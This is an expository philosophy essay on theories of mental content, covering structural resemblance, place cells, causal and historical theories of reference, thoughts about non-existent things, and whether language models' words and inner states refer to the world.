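So even if similarity is everywhere, only some of it is exploited. But this answer again depends on both causes and use. A system is sensitive to a relation only if changing the relation would change what happens downstream. Shea also needs a standard of success, which he takes from the history that made the behaviour persist. Asteroids had nothing to do with why frogs still snap at flies, so the match with the asteroids doesn't count. Two brains with exactly the same structure could therefore differ in content if they had different histories, which a pure resemblance theory cannot allow.

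Similarity still matters more here than in the bees' dances, which Shea could scramble without depriving them of content. A scrambled groove would not have got the car down the street. An added device could look up the correct turn for each numbered point on a scrambled card, but it would respond to the points one at a time and would no longer use the shape of the groove. When a system does exploit a relation, the match determined by the system's history helps explain its success and so, on Shea's theory, helps fix content.

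Artiga doubts that exploitation picks out anything special. Suppose bees near a sunflower field learn to associate yellow with nectar, while other bees learn to associate pink with nectar because a child has painted her father's flowers pink. When the paint comes off, the second group does worse, because the strong connection in their brains no longer matches a lasting link between colour and food. So the relation between the inner states matters to success, although the mechanism may be just two joined detectors. Shea's requirement that some component respond to the relation probably excludes this case. One could also require calculation with the states, or offline use, when current input from the surroundings is not driving them. Artiga worries that these extra features, rather than the structure, would then explain why the states count as representations. An animal that can plan a trip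 to an absent place has a good claim to represent that place, whatever the format of its inner states. This worry leaves open whether structure helps to determine which route the animal has in mind.

### What place cells show

Structural theorists' favourite example is the place cells of the hippocampus. In 1971, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported that some cells there fire mainly when a rat is in one particular area. Cells whose places are close together tend to activate each other, so the strength of this tendency matches nearness in the room. The cells' physical arrangement does not match the room's layout, because according to the studies Artiga cites, two neighbouring cells are no more likely to have neighbouring places than any other two.

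A single place cell indicates where the rat is. The structural claim is that the rat also uses the relations among the cells. Suppose a rat can reach food by a route through two places or a route through four. While the rat sits still, its place cells could activate one another in a chain along each route, and a further mechanism could select the shorter chain. Suppose the connections were then changed so that the longer route had the shorter chain, but each cell still fired at its own place. The rat would still register its location correctly but would set off on the longer route, which would be good evidence that it uses the relations among the cells.

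The available experiments are less direct. According to the 2015 review *Is there a pilot in the brain?*, cells that fired in a certain order as a rat explored can later fire again in that order, all within about 50 to 100 milliseconds, while the rat is resting. The review also cites evidence of sequences that run ahead of the animal, including a 2013 study by Pfeiffer and Foster in which rats crossed an open arena to a goal whose location they remembered. Before a rat set off, brief firing sequences tended to trace a path from its position to the goal, and they predicted the route it then took. This happened even when the combination of start and goal was new to the rat, so the sequences were not just repeats of an earlier run. The order of firing therefore carries information about routes that no single cell could carry. But these experiments only recorded the cells, so some other process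 might have chosen the route and produced the sequence as a side effect.

In 2020, Robinson and colleagues identified place cells in mice navigating a virtual environment, then used light to activate a few cells that fire at places important to the task. This was enough to bias the mice's behaviour. The experiment is better evidence than a recording that place cells affect behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about structure. If the rest of the brain treats each cell's firing as a sign that the mouse is at a certain place, activating that cell should change behaviour whether or not anything responds to the relations among the cells.

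*Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (2022) points out that a cell firing at the goal also doesn't show an animal how to get there from the other side of the arena. The study found that as animals learned where a goal was, ripples (short bursts of fast activity) quickly came to represent it, although the places cells responded to did not cluster around the goal. This favours a role for sequences over a mere increase in the number of indicators at the goal, but it too leaves open whether the animal used the order of firing.

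*Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* (2017) describes a computer model in which such sequences help with navigation. Sequences towards a goal arise from a memory of the goal together with the way activity moves through the network. The model stores no individual routes, yet some of its sequences trace new routes across familiar ground. A network could therefore exploit relations among its cells, though the model is not evidence that rats do.

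Some evidence also points the other way. The title of a 2023 study, *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus*, states its main result. Animals can also find a goal by keeping track of their own movements or heading for a landmark, so taking a new route does not by itself show that an animal used an inner map. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* (2023) found that people's brain activity patterns were more alike for sequences that led to the same goal than for those that led to different goals, even though the sequences overlapped equally. If the patterns mirrored the overlap between routes, they should have been equally alike. A structural theorist can reply that they mirror something else, such as where the routes lead, but she then has to show that the brain uses that match.

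### Whether anyone has observed such a representation

In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin argues that nobody has yet found a structural representation in a brain. He says such a representation must resemble its target, guide action through that resemblance, be able to do so in the target's absence, and allow the system to detect errors. Some well-known candidates are maps in the cortex, such as the one in which neighbouring areas respond to touch on neighbouring parts of the body. Facchin cites an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues (2016), who gave rats infrared sensors that fed into this map. Some of the connections followed the map's layout and others did not. All the rats became good at telling infrared lights apart. Connections that followed the layout only helped them learn faster, so the trained rats did not need the layout to do the task.

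Facchin accepts that this argument does not apply directly to place cells, because what matters there is which cells activate which. He objects instead that place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events, so individual cells don't pair neatly with individual places. This objection is less damaging than he suggests, because a group of cells could distinguish places even if each cell responded to several things, just as the letter *a* occurs in thousands of words without making them ambiguous. Facchin can fairly reply that someone must then specify which combinations of cells are the parts of the map. Exploitation might settle the question if the processes that read those combinations use them only to find routes, but finding that out would take experiments.

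Facchin also objects to theories on which the similarity holds between a whole range of possible firing patterns and a range of things. One group of cells can't produce all its patterns at once, so these patterns can't be parts of one object as the dots are parts of a map. But he allows that each pattern might still get its content from its place in the range. That would be enough for similarity to help fix content, even if the patterns aren't parts of one object.

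Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, thinks the difference between single maps and ranges of states is not very deep. A thermometer represents by magnitude, since its column rises with the temperature. It usually shows how the temperature at one place changes over time, but a grid of thermometers read at one moment would be a heat map. Maley concludes that structural representations are just analog representations, often with more dimensions. He uses "analog" in its everyday sense, not Dretske's. Maley describes nearby place cells as representing nearby places, which is wrong if the first "nearby" refers to where the cells are in the brain. But the strength with which two cells tend to activate each other is also a magnitude, so his account can still cover place cells.

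Maley holds that matching magnitudes are not enough for representation. A statue of Nikola Tesla in his office warms and cools with the air but does not represent the temperature. A thermometer does, he says, because of how people design and use it. His account therefore explains what kind of representation a thing is, but something other than similarity has to explain why it represents anything.

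### An accidental map and a closed suitcase

Suppose spilled ink formed a perfect street map of London by an astronomically unlikely accident. In an online discussion in 2024, two people disagreed about whether it would represent London. One of them, who regarded the brain as building models that predict its sensory input, thought a map clearly represents a city when many of its features correspond to the city's, a mapmaker or a learning process made them correspond, and the map helps people get around. The ink has the correspondence but no mapmaker, so this person considered it a borderline case of representation, as a virus is a borderline case of a living thing, and thought arguing about what it "really" represents was a waste of time. The other person thought the ink clearly would not represent London, because it is the same sort of accident as a cloud that happens to look like somebody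 but doesn't represent them, even if the ink is a less likely one.

The theories disagree about what the ink lacks, so the dispute is about more than the choice of a word. For Cummins, the ink depicts London and anything else with the same layout, but it has no target until someone applies it to a city. If representation depends on exploitation, the ink represents nothing while it lies unused on the floor. Once a visitor navigates by it, the match between ink and streets explains her success just as it would with a surveyed map. But she has no reason to expect the next street to be where the ink shows it. A surveyor's work would have given her that reason, and it would also have connected the map with London rather than with an exact copy of London elsewhere.

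The same discussion considered someone thinking about whatever is in a closed suitcase, which happens to be a sock. She has no idea whether it is a sock or an apple, so nothing in her mind resembles a sock in particular, yet she can wonder about it. The defender of inner models replied that the thinker does know something about it, for example that it is a physical object, is in the suitcase and is smaller than a bulldozer. But all this would be equally true of an apple, so what she knows doesn't explain why her thought is about the sock.

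A better explanation is that part of a model can represent something by its position in the structure. A blank patch on an explorer's map can stand for whatever lies there because of its position among the other marks. Similarly, the thinker's inner model of the suitcase may have an empty place inside it, which can stand for the contents without resembling them. This explains how she can think about the unknown sock, but not how she can think about that particular suitcase. If two identical suitcases come round on an airport carousel, her model fits both. She is thinking about the contents of one of them because she saw a friend pack it.

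### Models that learn only from text

Large language models are a less fanciful case of structure without direct contact. Many have learned only from text and have never seen a colour or visited a city. Yet Williams describes several studies in which their inner states match the world in structure. Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three models prompts that mentioned colours, and compared the resulting patterns of activity with a standard scheme that places each colour in a three-dimensional space. Terms for similar colours tended to produce similar patterns, and the match was modest but better than chance. Gurnee and Tegmark could read off places and dates from the activity of other models. Along certain dimensions, the activity for an event fell between that for earlier events and that for later ones.

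Williams warns that such a match between model and colours could be a side effect. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts partly because the colours are similar, so the statistics of the words already match the relations among the colours. A model that exploited only those statistics would therefore match the colours too.

Some evidence suggests that models are sensitive to relations among their states. Merullo and colleagues (2024) studied how models name capital cities. At a certain stage of processing, the models added a particular list of numbers to a pattern that would have led to "Poland", and the resulting pattern led to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list to the patterns for China and Somalia, the output moved towards "Beijing" and "Mogadishu" respectively. In 37 per cent of cases the addition had no effect. So the models seem to get from a country to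 its capital by adding roughly the same list of numbers each time, though not in every case.

That doesn't settle whether the step corresponds to a relation between countries and cities or to one between words. Williams, following Shea, looks for the answer in how the model was trained. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word, and training rewards likely words whether or not they make a true statement. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model with only this training would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", since that is what most people would write. Many models are then trained further on people's judgments about which answers are helpful and honest. For these models, Williams argues, success includes getting the facts right, so "Warsaw" would be a failure.

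The task alone does not show which match a model exploits, because a model might predict words using an inner map of the world. Williams therefore proposes changing the two matches separately. For example, writers probably mention Sydney with Australia more often than Canberra, so one could push a model's inner states towards the true pairs of countries and capitals, or towards the most common pairs of words, and see which change helps more. Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this. When they pushed the activity for a city away from the pattern that fitted its real latitude and longitude, two models became much worse at naming its country. Pushing it towards that pattern helped a little. They did not try the same with word statistics, however, and they scored the answers by truth, although these models had learned only to predict text. Their result shows that the spatial structure affects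 the output, but not yet that the models represent places rather than facts about place names.

This is somewhat encouraging for causal theorists. One structure fits both the cities and the words for them, so structure alone can't determine which of them the model's states are about. Text connects a model to Warsaw indirectly, through people who have been there and written about it. Williams sees a difficulty with this connection too, since people often write about things that are absent, false or fictional.

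### Causes for the subject, structure for the predicate

Causes seem good at connecting a thought with one particular thing, and structure at relating many possible states to many possible conditions. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, therefore uses both to explain how a state can be true or false, which requires it to point to something and say something about it. Causal history determines what the state points to, since causation, like reference, has a direction and picks out particular things. Something like isomorphism determines what the state says. One structure can match many others, which suits this role because a predicate such as "is brown" also applies to many things. Biological function explains why the state is a representation at all.

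Collins applies the theory to recordings from single brain cells in macaques that were comparing vibrations on the skin. Suppose one cell normally fires faster the higher the frequency of the vibration. A vibration of 20 cycles per second reaches the skin, but random noise makes the cell fire at the rate that normally goes with 24. The cell's state is about the vibration that caused it, and it misrepresents that vibration as having a frequency of 24. Error is possible because what the state is about and how it represents that thing depend on different facts. Stampe drew much the same distinction for tree rings, except that he used a hypothetical cause, not structure, to determine how the rings represent what they are about.

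Stampe's version would also work for a scrambled cell, in which each frequency had its own firing rate but the rates came in no particular order. To show that structure is needed, Collins has to point to something a scrambled cell could not do, and comparison is a plausible candidate. If the monkey's brain decides which of two vibrations was faster by subtracting one firing rate from the other, then scrambling the rates would ruin its decisions, even though each rate still went with one frequency. An orderly code also gives meaning to the rate for a frequency the monkey has never felt.

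However, structure cannot determine the predicate by itself. Some of the cells that Collins discusses fire faster as the frequency rises, and others fire more slowly. Both kinds keep the frequencies in order, one forwards and the other in reverse. Someone who knew only that a cell's firing rates matched the series of frequencies could not tell whether its highest rate stood for the fastest vibration or the slowest. She would also have to know which vibrations produce the high rates, or what the monkey does when those rates occur.

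## Thoughts about kinds, strangers, unseen things and things that do not exist

On Collins's theory, a brain state is about whatever caused it, which works well for a vibration on a monkey's skin. But the woman at the window can also think about Napoleon, dogs she will never meet, unicorns and the number seven. None of these has acted on her senses, and unicorns and the number seven have never acted on anything.

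### People known only by name

Suppose a student called Luke, who has never heard of Peano, reads an article that consists of one sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats it to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, use this case to show how little a person needs to know about someone to refer to him. The case also counts against explaining reference by a match. Luke's only information about Peano fits Gödel, so if his thought were about whatever it matched best, it would be about Gödel. In Ockham's example a likeness fitted two white patches equally well, but Luke's information fits the wrong man better than the right one.

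The case resembles examples that the American philosopher Saul Kripke used in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Kripke held that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of speakers. Peano's parents named a baby, other people learned the name from them, and it was passed on until it reached the article's author and then Luke. The name can change along the way, as when the Greek "Aristoteles" became "Aristotle", so speakers in the chain don't even have to use names that sound alike.

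However, causes alone do not keep a name attached to its bearer. Kripke imagined hearing the name "Napoleon" and deciding to give it to his pet aardvark. A causal chain runs from the emperor to this new use, but the name now refers to the aardvark. Kripke therefore required that anyone who picks up a name intend to use it with the same reference as the speaker who passed it on. Ostertag (2025) points out in *Language Models and Externalism* that Kripke carefully avoided causal vocabulary in describing how reference passes between speakers. An intention to keep a name's reference is itself about something, so Kripke's chain is not yet a naturalistic account.

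A naturalist might try to replace the intention with something simpler, such as a fact about which inner state produces the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, suggest that a reader like Luke defers to the article without thinking about it, because reading it gave him a concept that he now expresses with "Peano". If he later named an aardvark "Peano", he would form a second concept, which would explain his new use of the name. They count this as an implicit intention, but a naturalist might try to describe it as a fact of the simpler kind. The distality problem then returns. Peano, the textbooks and the article all helped to cause Luke's concept, so something still has to make it a concept of the man and not of the article, as the intention did in Kripke's account.

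In 1973 the British philosopher Gareth Evans described a case in which a name's reference changed even though speakers intended to preserve it. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island, although he meant to use it as they did. Everyone since then has meant to use it as earlier speakers did. By Kripke's rule, people who think about Madagascar today would be thinking about part of the mainland.

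Kripke replied that the present intention to refer to the island overrides the older one. This is plausible, but it explains reference by yet another intention. Evans proposed instead that a name refers to the main causal source of the information people associate with it. Nearly everything in today's atlases under "Madagascar" comes from the island, so the name refers to the island. This account is more useful to a naturalist, but it seems to go wrong for Luke, whose one piece of information comes from Gödel's proof. Evans's rule gives the right answer only if we count the whole community's information, most of which comes from Peano.

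Michael Devitt suggested that people attach a name to its bearer again each time they use it in the bearer's presence. Sailors and settlers did this on Madagascar thousands of times, until these occasions outweighed the name's earlier history. Devitt's proposal also handles Luke's case, since hardly anyone used "Peano" in Gödel's presence. It doesn't say when "Madagascar" changed its reference, but there may be no exact moment. *The Links of Causal Chains* treats the spread of names as one of the mechanisms that may explain both why language is stable and how it can change.

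None of these replies requires the name or the thought to resemble its bearer, but they all depend on people who met the bearer and could already think about him. Luke's thought about Peano therefore depends on other people's perceptual thoughts, and a theory of names can be no better supported than the theory of perception it depends on.

### Which kind a sample belongs to

In 1975 Hilary Putnam extended this approach from people to kinds of thing. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that a different liquid, which he called XYZ, fills its rivers. XYZ looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew any chemistry, a person on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs and the same mental images. Yet Putnam held that her word "water" applied only to H₂O and her counterpart's only to XYZ. On his account,

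*x* is water if and only if *x* is the same liquid as most of the samples that people here call "water".

Similarity is essential to this rule, because without the same-liquid relation "water" would apply only to the samples themselves. But the relation holds between bodies of liquid, and nothing in the thinker has to resemble water. The similarity need not be visible either. A muddy puddle is mostly water even though it looks quite unlike a glass of water, and XYZ looks exactly like the samples but is not water.

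Putnam's rule also explains why D should be about all dogs and not just those that cause it, a question Cummins raised. D is about a dog asleep behind a hedge, which has never affected the woman, because it is the same kind of animal as the dogs that have. For the person who learned from only one of two watery liquids, the rule leads to the opposite conclusion from Dretske's.

But every sample belongs to many kinds. The spaniel is a dog, a mammal, an animal and a pet, so "the same kind as this" could mean any of these. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is whether we are sampling the spaniel *as* a dog or *as* a mammal.

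Ostertag raises a closely related question about water. We can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ by pointing out that H₂O figures in the word's history on Earth and XYZ does not. But the history doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was present wherever H₂O was. Ostertag then considers deferring to chemists, who might use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O. But chemists also ask for a glass of water at lunch. Even at work, a chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, while one studying the effects of isotopes may need something more exact. So the word's history alone doesn't determine which of their uses the rest of us defer to.

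A better account combines the samples with what people are disposed to call "water". The table shows how both tests apply to people who know no chemistry.

| Property | Do the samples have it? | Would people usually call a liquid with it "water"? |
|---|---|---|
| Being H₂O | Yes | Yes |
| Containing oxygen | Yes | No |
| Being a liquid | Yes | No |
| Being XYZ | No | Yes |
| Being H₂O or XYZ | Yes | Yes |

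The samples rule out XYZ, and people's dispositions rule out oxygen, because many liquids that contain it, such as olive oil, don't strike anyone as water. But "H₂O or XYZ" passes both tests, so the disjunction problem returns.

A thinker could rule out the disjunction by intending to name a single substance, but she would already need the concept of a substance. If she got that concept from samples, the same problem arises, because those samples also belonged to many kinds.

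It seems more promising to choose the property that explains the features people respond to. Being H₂O explains why the samples are clear, flow easily and boil when they do. Containing oxygen does not explain this, and including "or XYZ" in the explanation adds nothing, because no sample was XYZ. This answer appeals only to causes and to the features of the samples. It works less neatly for dogs. Being a mammal explains the spaniel's fur, being a dog explains its bark, and being a spaniel explains its long ears. If the woman also responds to terriers but not to cats, being a dog is probably the best explanation of what she responds to. But she also responds to foxes at dusk, and what dogs and foxes have in common explains that. To exclude foxes, the theorist needs one of the solutions to the problem of error, such as an appeal to function.

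Some words, such as "jade", may not refer to any single kind, because no one chemical structure explains why all the samples looked as they did.

This account does not need similarity among the woman's brain states to determine which animals she is thinking about. She tends to group spaniels with terriers, and the two presumably produce similar patterns in her brain. But if we replaced each pattern with a different one and left her groupings as they were, the same property would still explain those groupings, so her thought would still be about the same kind. The similarity may still explain how she learned to sort animals so quickly.

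### Unicorns, Vulcan and numbers

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, later named Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades, until Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the orbit without it. Neither Vulcan nor unicorns exist, so they cannot cause anyone's thoughts about them.

Causal theorists can reply that they offered only a sufficient condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stampe, Dretske and Fodor all put their theories in this form, so a thought that lacks the right cause is not a counterexample. According to the entry, this reply is ad hoc for unicorns, because they would be ordinary physical things if they existed. The reply also reduces what the theory explains. If thoughts about unicorns get their content in some other way, the theory explains only one way a thought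 can be about something, not what it is for a thought to be about something. The other way might be resemblance, which Fodor granted has the advantage here.

A better answer is that the concept of a unicorn has parts. Horses and horns exist, so they can give content to the concepts *horse* and *horn*, which the thinker then combines. Le Verrier could similarly have combined *planet*, *Mercury*, *sun* and *between*. This explains how people can think about things that nobody has met, and it fits how they explain such things to each other.

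Causal links to horses and horns explain only the parts of a thought about unicorns. A horse with a horn glued to its forehead is not a unicorn, and neither is a horn with a horse carved on it, so the way the parts combine matters too. The thought therefore needs some rule for getting from the parts to the whole, which the causal links do not supply. The arrangement of the concepts need not mirror the arrangement of the animal, as it would in Wittgenstein's picture theory, since languages can mark the same relation by word order or by word endings.

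The complex-concept answer is also less convincing for someone who has only seen the name. Suppose Luke reads that Vulcan is a moon of Saturn. He is wrong about Vulcan, although he knows none of Le Verrier's description. His thought presumably gets its content through a chain of speakers that leads back to Le Verrier's mistaken proposal, so it depends on someone else's complex concept.

Fodor could also appeal to laws. A law can connect two properties even if nothing has one of them, so it might be a law that unicorns cause the thought of a unicorn, even though there are none. Theories that count actual encounters, like Rupert's, cannot use this answer, and neither can theories that rely only on past success with unicorns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the answer also fails for Vulcan, because laws relate properties and Vulcan was supposed to be a particular planet. It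 is also unclear what makes the law true. If a unicorn walked past, the woman would think *unicorn* because she knows from pictures and stories what unicorns are meant to look like. The law then depends on her knowledge, part of which it was supposed to explain.

Angela Mendelovici's example of heaviness is more troublesome because here the thought does have a regular cause. Suppose someone has an inner state that represents objects as intrinsically heavy, meaning equally heavy wherever they are. No object has that property. But rocks and anvils regularly cause the state, and it leads the person to expect an anvil to be just as hard to lift on the moon. If the state meant whatever regularly causes it, it would mean something true of anvils on Earth, and the mistaken expectation would be hard to explain. Artiga has defended theories based on function against such cases, and Mendelovici has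 replied. A causal theorist might treat the idea of intrinsic heaviness as another complex concept, but would then have to show that it has parts.

Numbers and logical concepts are harder still for causal accounts, because neither the addition function nor negation causes anything. Yet the thought that unicorns do not exist contains negation. Building complex concepts from simpler ones therefore requires some concepts, such as *not* and *and*, whose content does not come from causes. Causal theorists can reply that they offered only a sufficient condition. This reply is less ad hoc here, because they can point to a difference in the kind of thing represented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that these concepts might get their content from their role in reasoning.

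Structural similarity is also more plausible as an account of thoughts about numbers than of thoughts about dogs. A set of inner states could match the whole numbers under addition, as the states of a calculator roughly do. The match would not be unique, since doubling every number preserves addition (2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 + 6 = 10). Doubling does not preserve multiplication (2 × 3 = 6 would become 4 × 6 = 12, which is false), so requiring the states to match under multiplication as well excludes some rivals. Other collections will still match if one defines the operations on them to suit. Extra matches were a serious problem for thoughts about dogs, because a thought is about the spaniel and not its duplicate. But some philosophers of mathematics think that there is nothing more to the numbers than their structure, and on that view the remaining matches may not be a problem.

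### The future, and thoughts about themselves

If the woman thinks that it will rain tomorrow, tomorrow's rain has not caused her thought. Clouds may cause both the thought and the rain, as one broadcast produces the same picture on two screens, so her thought may carry information about the rain. But the thought would still be about tomorrow's rain if the clouds blew away and no rain fell. A causal account can explain the thought more easily by its parts. She has often encountered rain, and she has lived through many days that followed one another. She learned from them what it is for one day to follow another, and she can apply that relation to today and tomorrow.

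This lets her think about the future in general terms. *Singular Representation* (Openshaw, 2018) contrasts a person's thought about a cat in front of her with a thought about the first cat born at sea, whichever cat that was. She could have had the second thought even if that cat had never existed. Similarly, a thought about the first child born in 2100 is about a particular child, if at all, only because that child fits a description. Causes therefore explain what the description means, but they do not link the thought to the child. Fitting a description is not a kind of similarity either, since the description does not resemble a child.

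Thoughts can also be about themselves, as "This thought was caused by LSD" seems to be. In an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Todd Buras (2009) reasons that nothing causes itself, so causation cannot make such a thought about itself. The causal theorist can again say that the thought has parts, and that the concepts *thought* and *LSD* have ordinary causes. The remaining concept, *this*, seems to follow a rule on which *this thought* refers to the thought that contains it, and the rule does not require the thought to cause itself. Resemblance does not explain such thoughts any better, since every thought resembles itself and would therefore be about itself.

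### Words and states in language models

Philosophers have recently applied these ideas to large language models, many of which were trained only on text. Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke's message about Peano with ants that happen to trace the same sentence in the sand. The ants' pattern refers to nobody. Like Luke, a model has never met Peano, but it was trained on words whose histories lead back to their referents. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that lack of contact with the world does not by itself prevent a model's words from referring. They leave open whether models belong to a community of speakers, and whether they can have even a minimal intention to use words as the community does.

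Ostertag replies that a word's history cannot determine its reference, as the example of oxygen shows. But that objection applies as much to a theory of human words as to one of models' words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more directly that models cannot have the necessary intentions. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the text is about animals or cricket. That is true of the list of numbers a typical model starts with, but not of its later processing. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of the model BERT in which the patterns for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. The aardvark case is a better argument for the sceptics, because it suggests that reference requires some intention to defer, and nobody has shown that models have one.

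In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that names and many kind terms in a language model's output inherit their reference through training, even if models have no mental states. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls this strategy needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but accepts that its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false.

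Even if Koch is right, this shows only that the words have derived meaning, as the ink in a printed book does. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's inner states can be about the world if they carry information about it and training selected them for doing so. Text can supply the information, because the people who wrote it live in the world. Further training that rewards accurate answers can supply the selection. They conclude that a model needs neither a camera nor a body for its states to be about things.

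Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that such a model has only a derivative connection to the world, through the people who rate its answers. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, but a false answer has no such consequence for a model unless a rater notices it. This is a fair worry about training, because if raters reward whatever they believe, a state may have the function of tracking their beliefs rather than the facts. But the same is true of a pupil whose teacher marks her work, and few would conclude that she cannot think about the French Revolution. The objection is weaker where something other than opinion determines the reward, such as whether a program runs.

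*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that if models do refer, it is because people's use of words to refer has left patterns in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations. Those relations alone would not determine what a model's states are about. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something has to connect one of them with our world. They now add that even states connected to the world may not match human concepts. A model trained on a lot of text about water might group things by a feature that helps it predict text or get rewards but that people have no word for.

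## Rival accounts: inference, interpretation and conscious experience

Causal theorists explain how a thinker's network of inner states connects to the world by starting from the things that act on her. Other philosophers start from the links among her concepts, from the interpretation that makes best sense of her behaviour, or from what her experience is like.

Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 questions, including whether they were externalists or internalists about mental content. Externalists think that having certain thoughts requires being related to the environment in the right way, while internalists think it depends only on the thinker's intrinsic properties (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Externalism About Mental Content*). Of the 1,514 who answered, 58 per cent accepted or leaned towards externalism, 26 per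 cent favoured internalism, and 24 per cent gave another answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). Respondents could choose more than one answer. The survey also asked what grounds intentionality, a question that 717 philosophers answered.

| Answer | Accepted or leaned towards it |
|---|---|
| Causal or teleological relations | 35% |
| Interpretation | 15% |
| Nothing (intentionality is primitive) | 14% |
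| Conscious experience | 13% |
| Inference | 9% |
| Other | 29% |

The survey did not include resemblance as an answer. Externalism is more popular than causal theories, perhaps because one can think that the environment matters to content without thinking that causes mostly determine content.

### Links among concepts

Someone who believes that it is cold and raining can infer that it is raining. If she believes separately that it is cold and that it is raining, she can combine the two beliefs. The concept *and* seems to consist only of these inferences, and she can have it without anything acting on her senses. Inferential-role theories extend this idea to other concepts. On such a theory, a concept is the concept *dog* because of its links to other thoughts, such as that the thing is an animal and that it was once a puppy.

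Inference explains some differences in thought that causes do not. Hearts and kidneys may always occur together, which made them hard for Dretske to separate, but people infer different things from having a heart than from having a kidney. In *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, Rupert discusses Mary, who believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* but has never heard that his real name was Samuel Clemens. She would deny that Clemens wrote the book. Her concepts of Twain and Clemens are about the same man but are linked differently to her other beliefs.

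Fodor answered that the two beliefs have the same content but different vehicles, and Rupert defends a similar answer. It works well for Mary alone but less well for groups. Suppose that Superman is real and a villain approaches a crowd. Some people beg Clark Kent to put on his costume, and others run. To explain this as Fodor explains Mary, one apparently has to say that everyone who begs uses the same type of vehicle for Kent, though the connections in their brains differ greatly.

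Inferential-role theories have trouble with shared thoughts too. A vet and a small child draw different conclusions from the fact that something is a dog. If every inference contributes to content, they have different concepts, and they do not really disagree when the child says that dogs lay eggs and the vet denies it. If only some inferences contribute, the theorist must say which ones. Inferences alone also do not determine what a thought is about. In Putnam's thought experiment, people on Earth and Twin Earth connect "water" with the same beliefs but are thinking about different liquids.

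A purely inferential theory involves similarity between one person's network of concepts and another's. If the theorist also wants the network's pattern to pick out dogs, she needs a structural similarity between the network and the world, and Newman's objection to Russell also applies to her theory.

### Whether recognising a dog takes a theory of dogs

Cummins (1997), in *The Lot of the Casual Theory of Mental Content*, argues that causal theories conflict with an elementary fact about perception, which is that detecting distant things generally requires something like a theory of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in steps that one can put as follows:

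1. On a causal theory, every basic mental symbol needs a mechanism that detects what the symbol stands for.
2. A brain is finite, so it has only finitely many such symbols. But there is no limit to the number of different thoughts a person could have, so the symbols must combine into thoughts much as words combine into sentences.
3. To detect dogs, the woman must know such things as that dogs have tails, fur and four legs.
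4. Knowing these things already requires mental symbols.

So she can't have symbols until she can detect things, which itself requires symbols. This circularity doesn't affect every symbol. A child could learn to recognise fur before dogs, and some of the most basic symbols may have detectors that need no knowledge at all, like the fibres in a frog's optic nerve that respond to small dark objects. But the belief that dogs have tails seems to contain the concept *dog*, which the causal theorist was trying to explain.

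The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rupert replied at length in 2001. In his later paper on Mary and Mark Twain, he argues that beliefs can form part of the causal link between a thing and a symbol without being part of what the symbol means. He cites Fodor's condition that one must be able to describe the link without mentioning the content of those beliefs. An astronomer needs a telescope to see Neptune, but she sees the planet, not the lens. Likewise, the woman's beliefs about tails may help dogs cause D even though D is not about tails.

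This explains how D can mean *dog* once the beliefs are in place, but not how she could acquire D if the beliefs already contain it. In 1975, Fodor had raised a similar puzzle about learning. If learning a concept means testing a hypothesis about which things belong together, the learner must already be able to think the hypothesis, and so must already have the concept. Fodor concluded that nobody learns basic concepts.

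In *The origins of concepts*, Weiskopf (2020) rejects the assumption that all learning is hypothesis testing. He counts a change as learning if a psychological process produces it in response to the environment, it lasts, and it helps the creature perform a mental task better or perform a new one. A child might store the shapes of a few dogs and come to pay more attention to the features that distinguish them from cats. She can do both without confirming a belief about dogs. Weiskopf is not replying to Cummins, but his account suggests how D could start responding to dogs before the child knows anything *about dogs*. He allows that acquiring concepts such as *X-ray* and *cell* takes a good deal of theory, so Cummins's argument may still show something about them.

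If the child recognises a new dog by comparing its look with stored shapes, resemblance helps explain why dogs cause D. This resemblance is between two patterns in her head. On a causal theory, D would have the same content if a different mechanism produced the same link to dogs.

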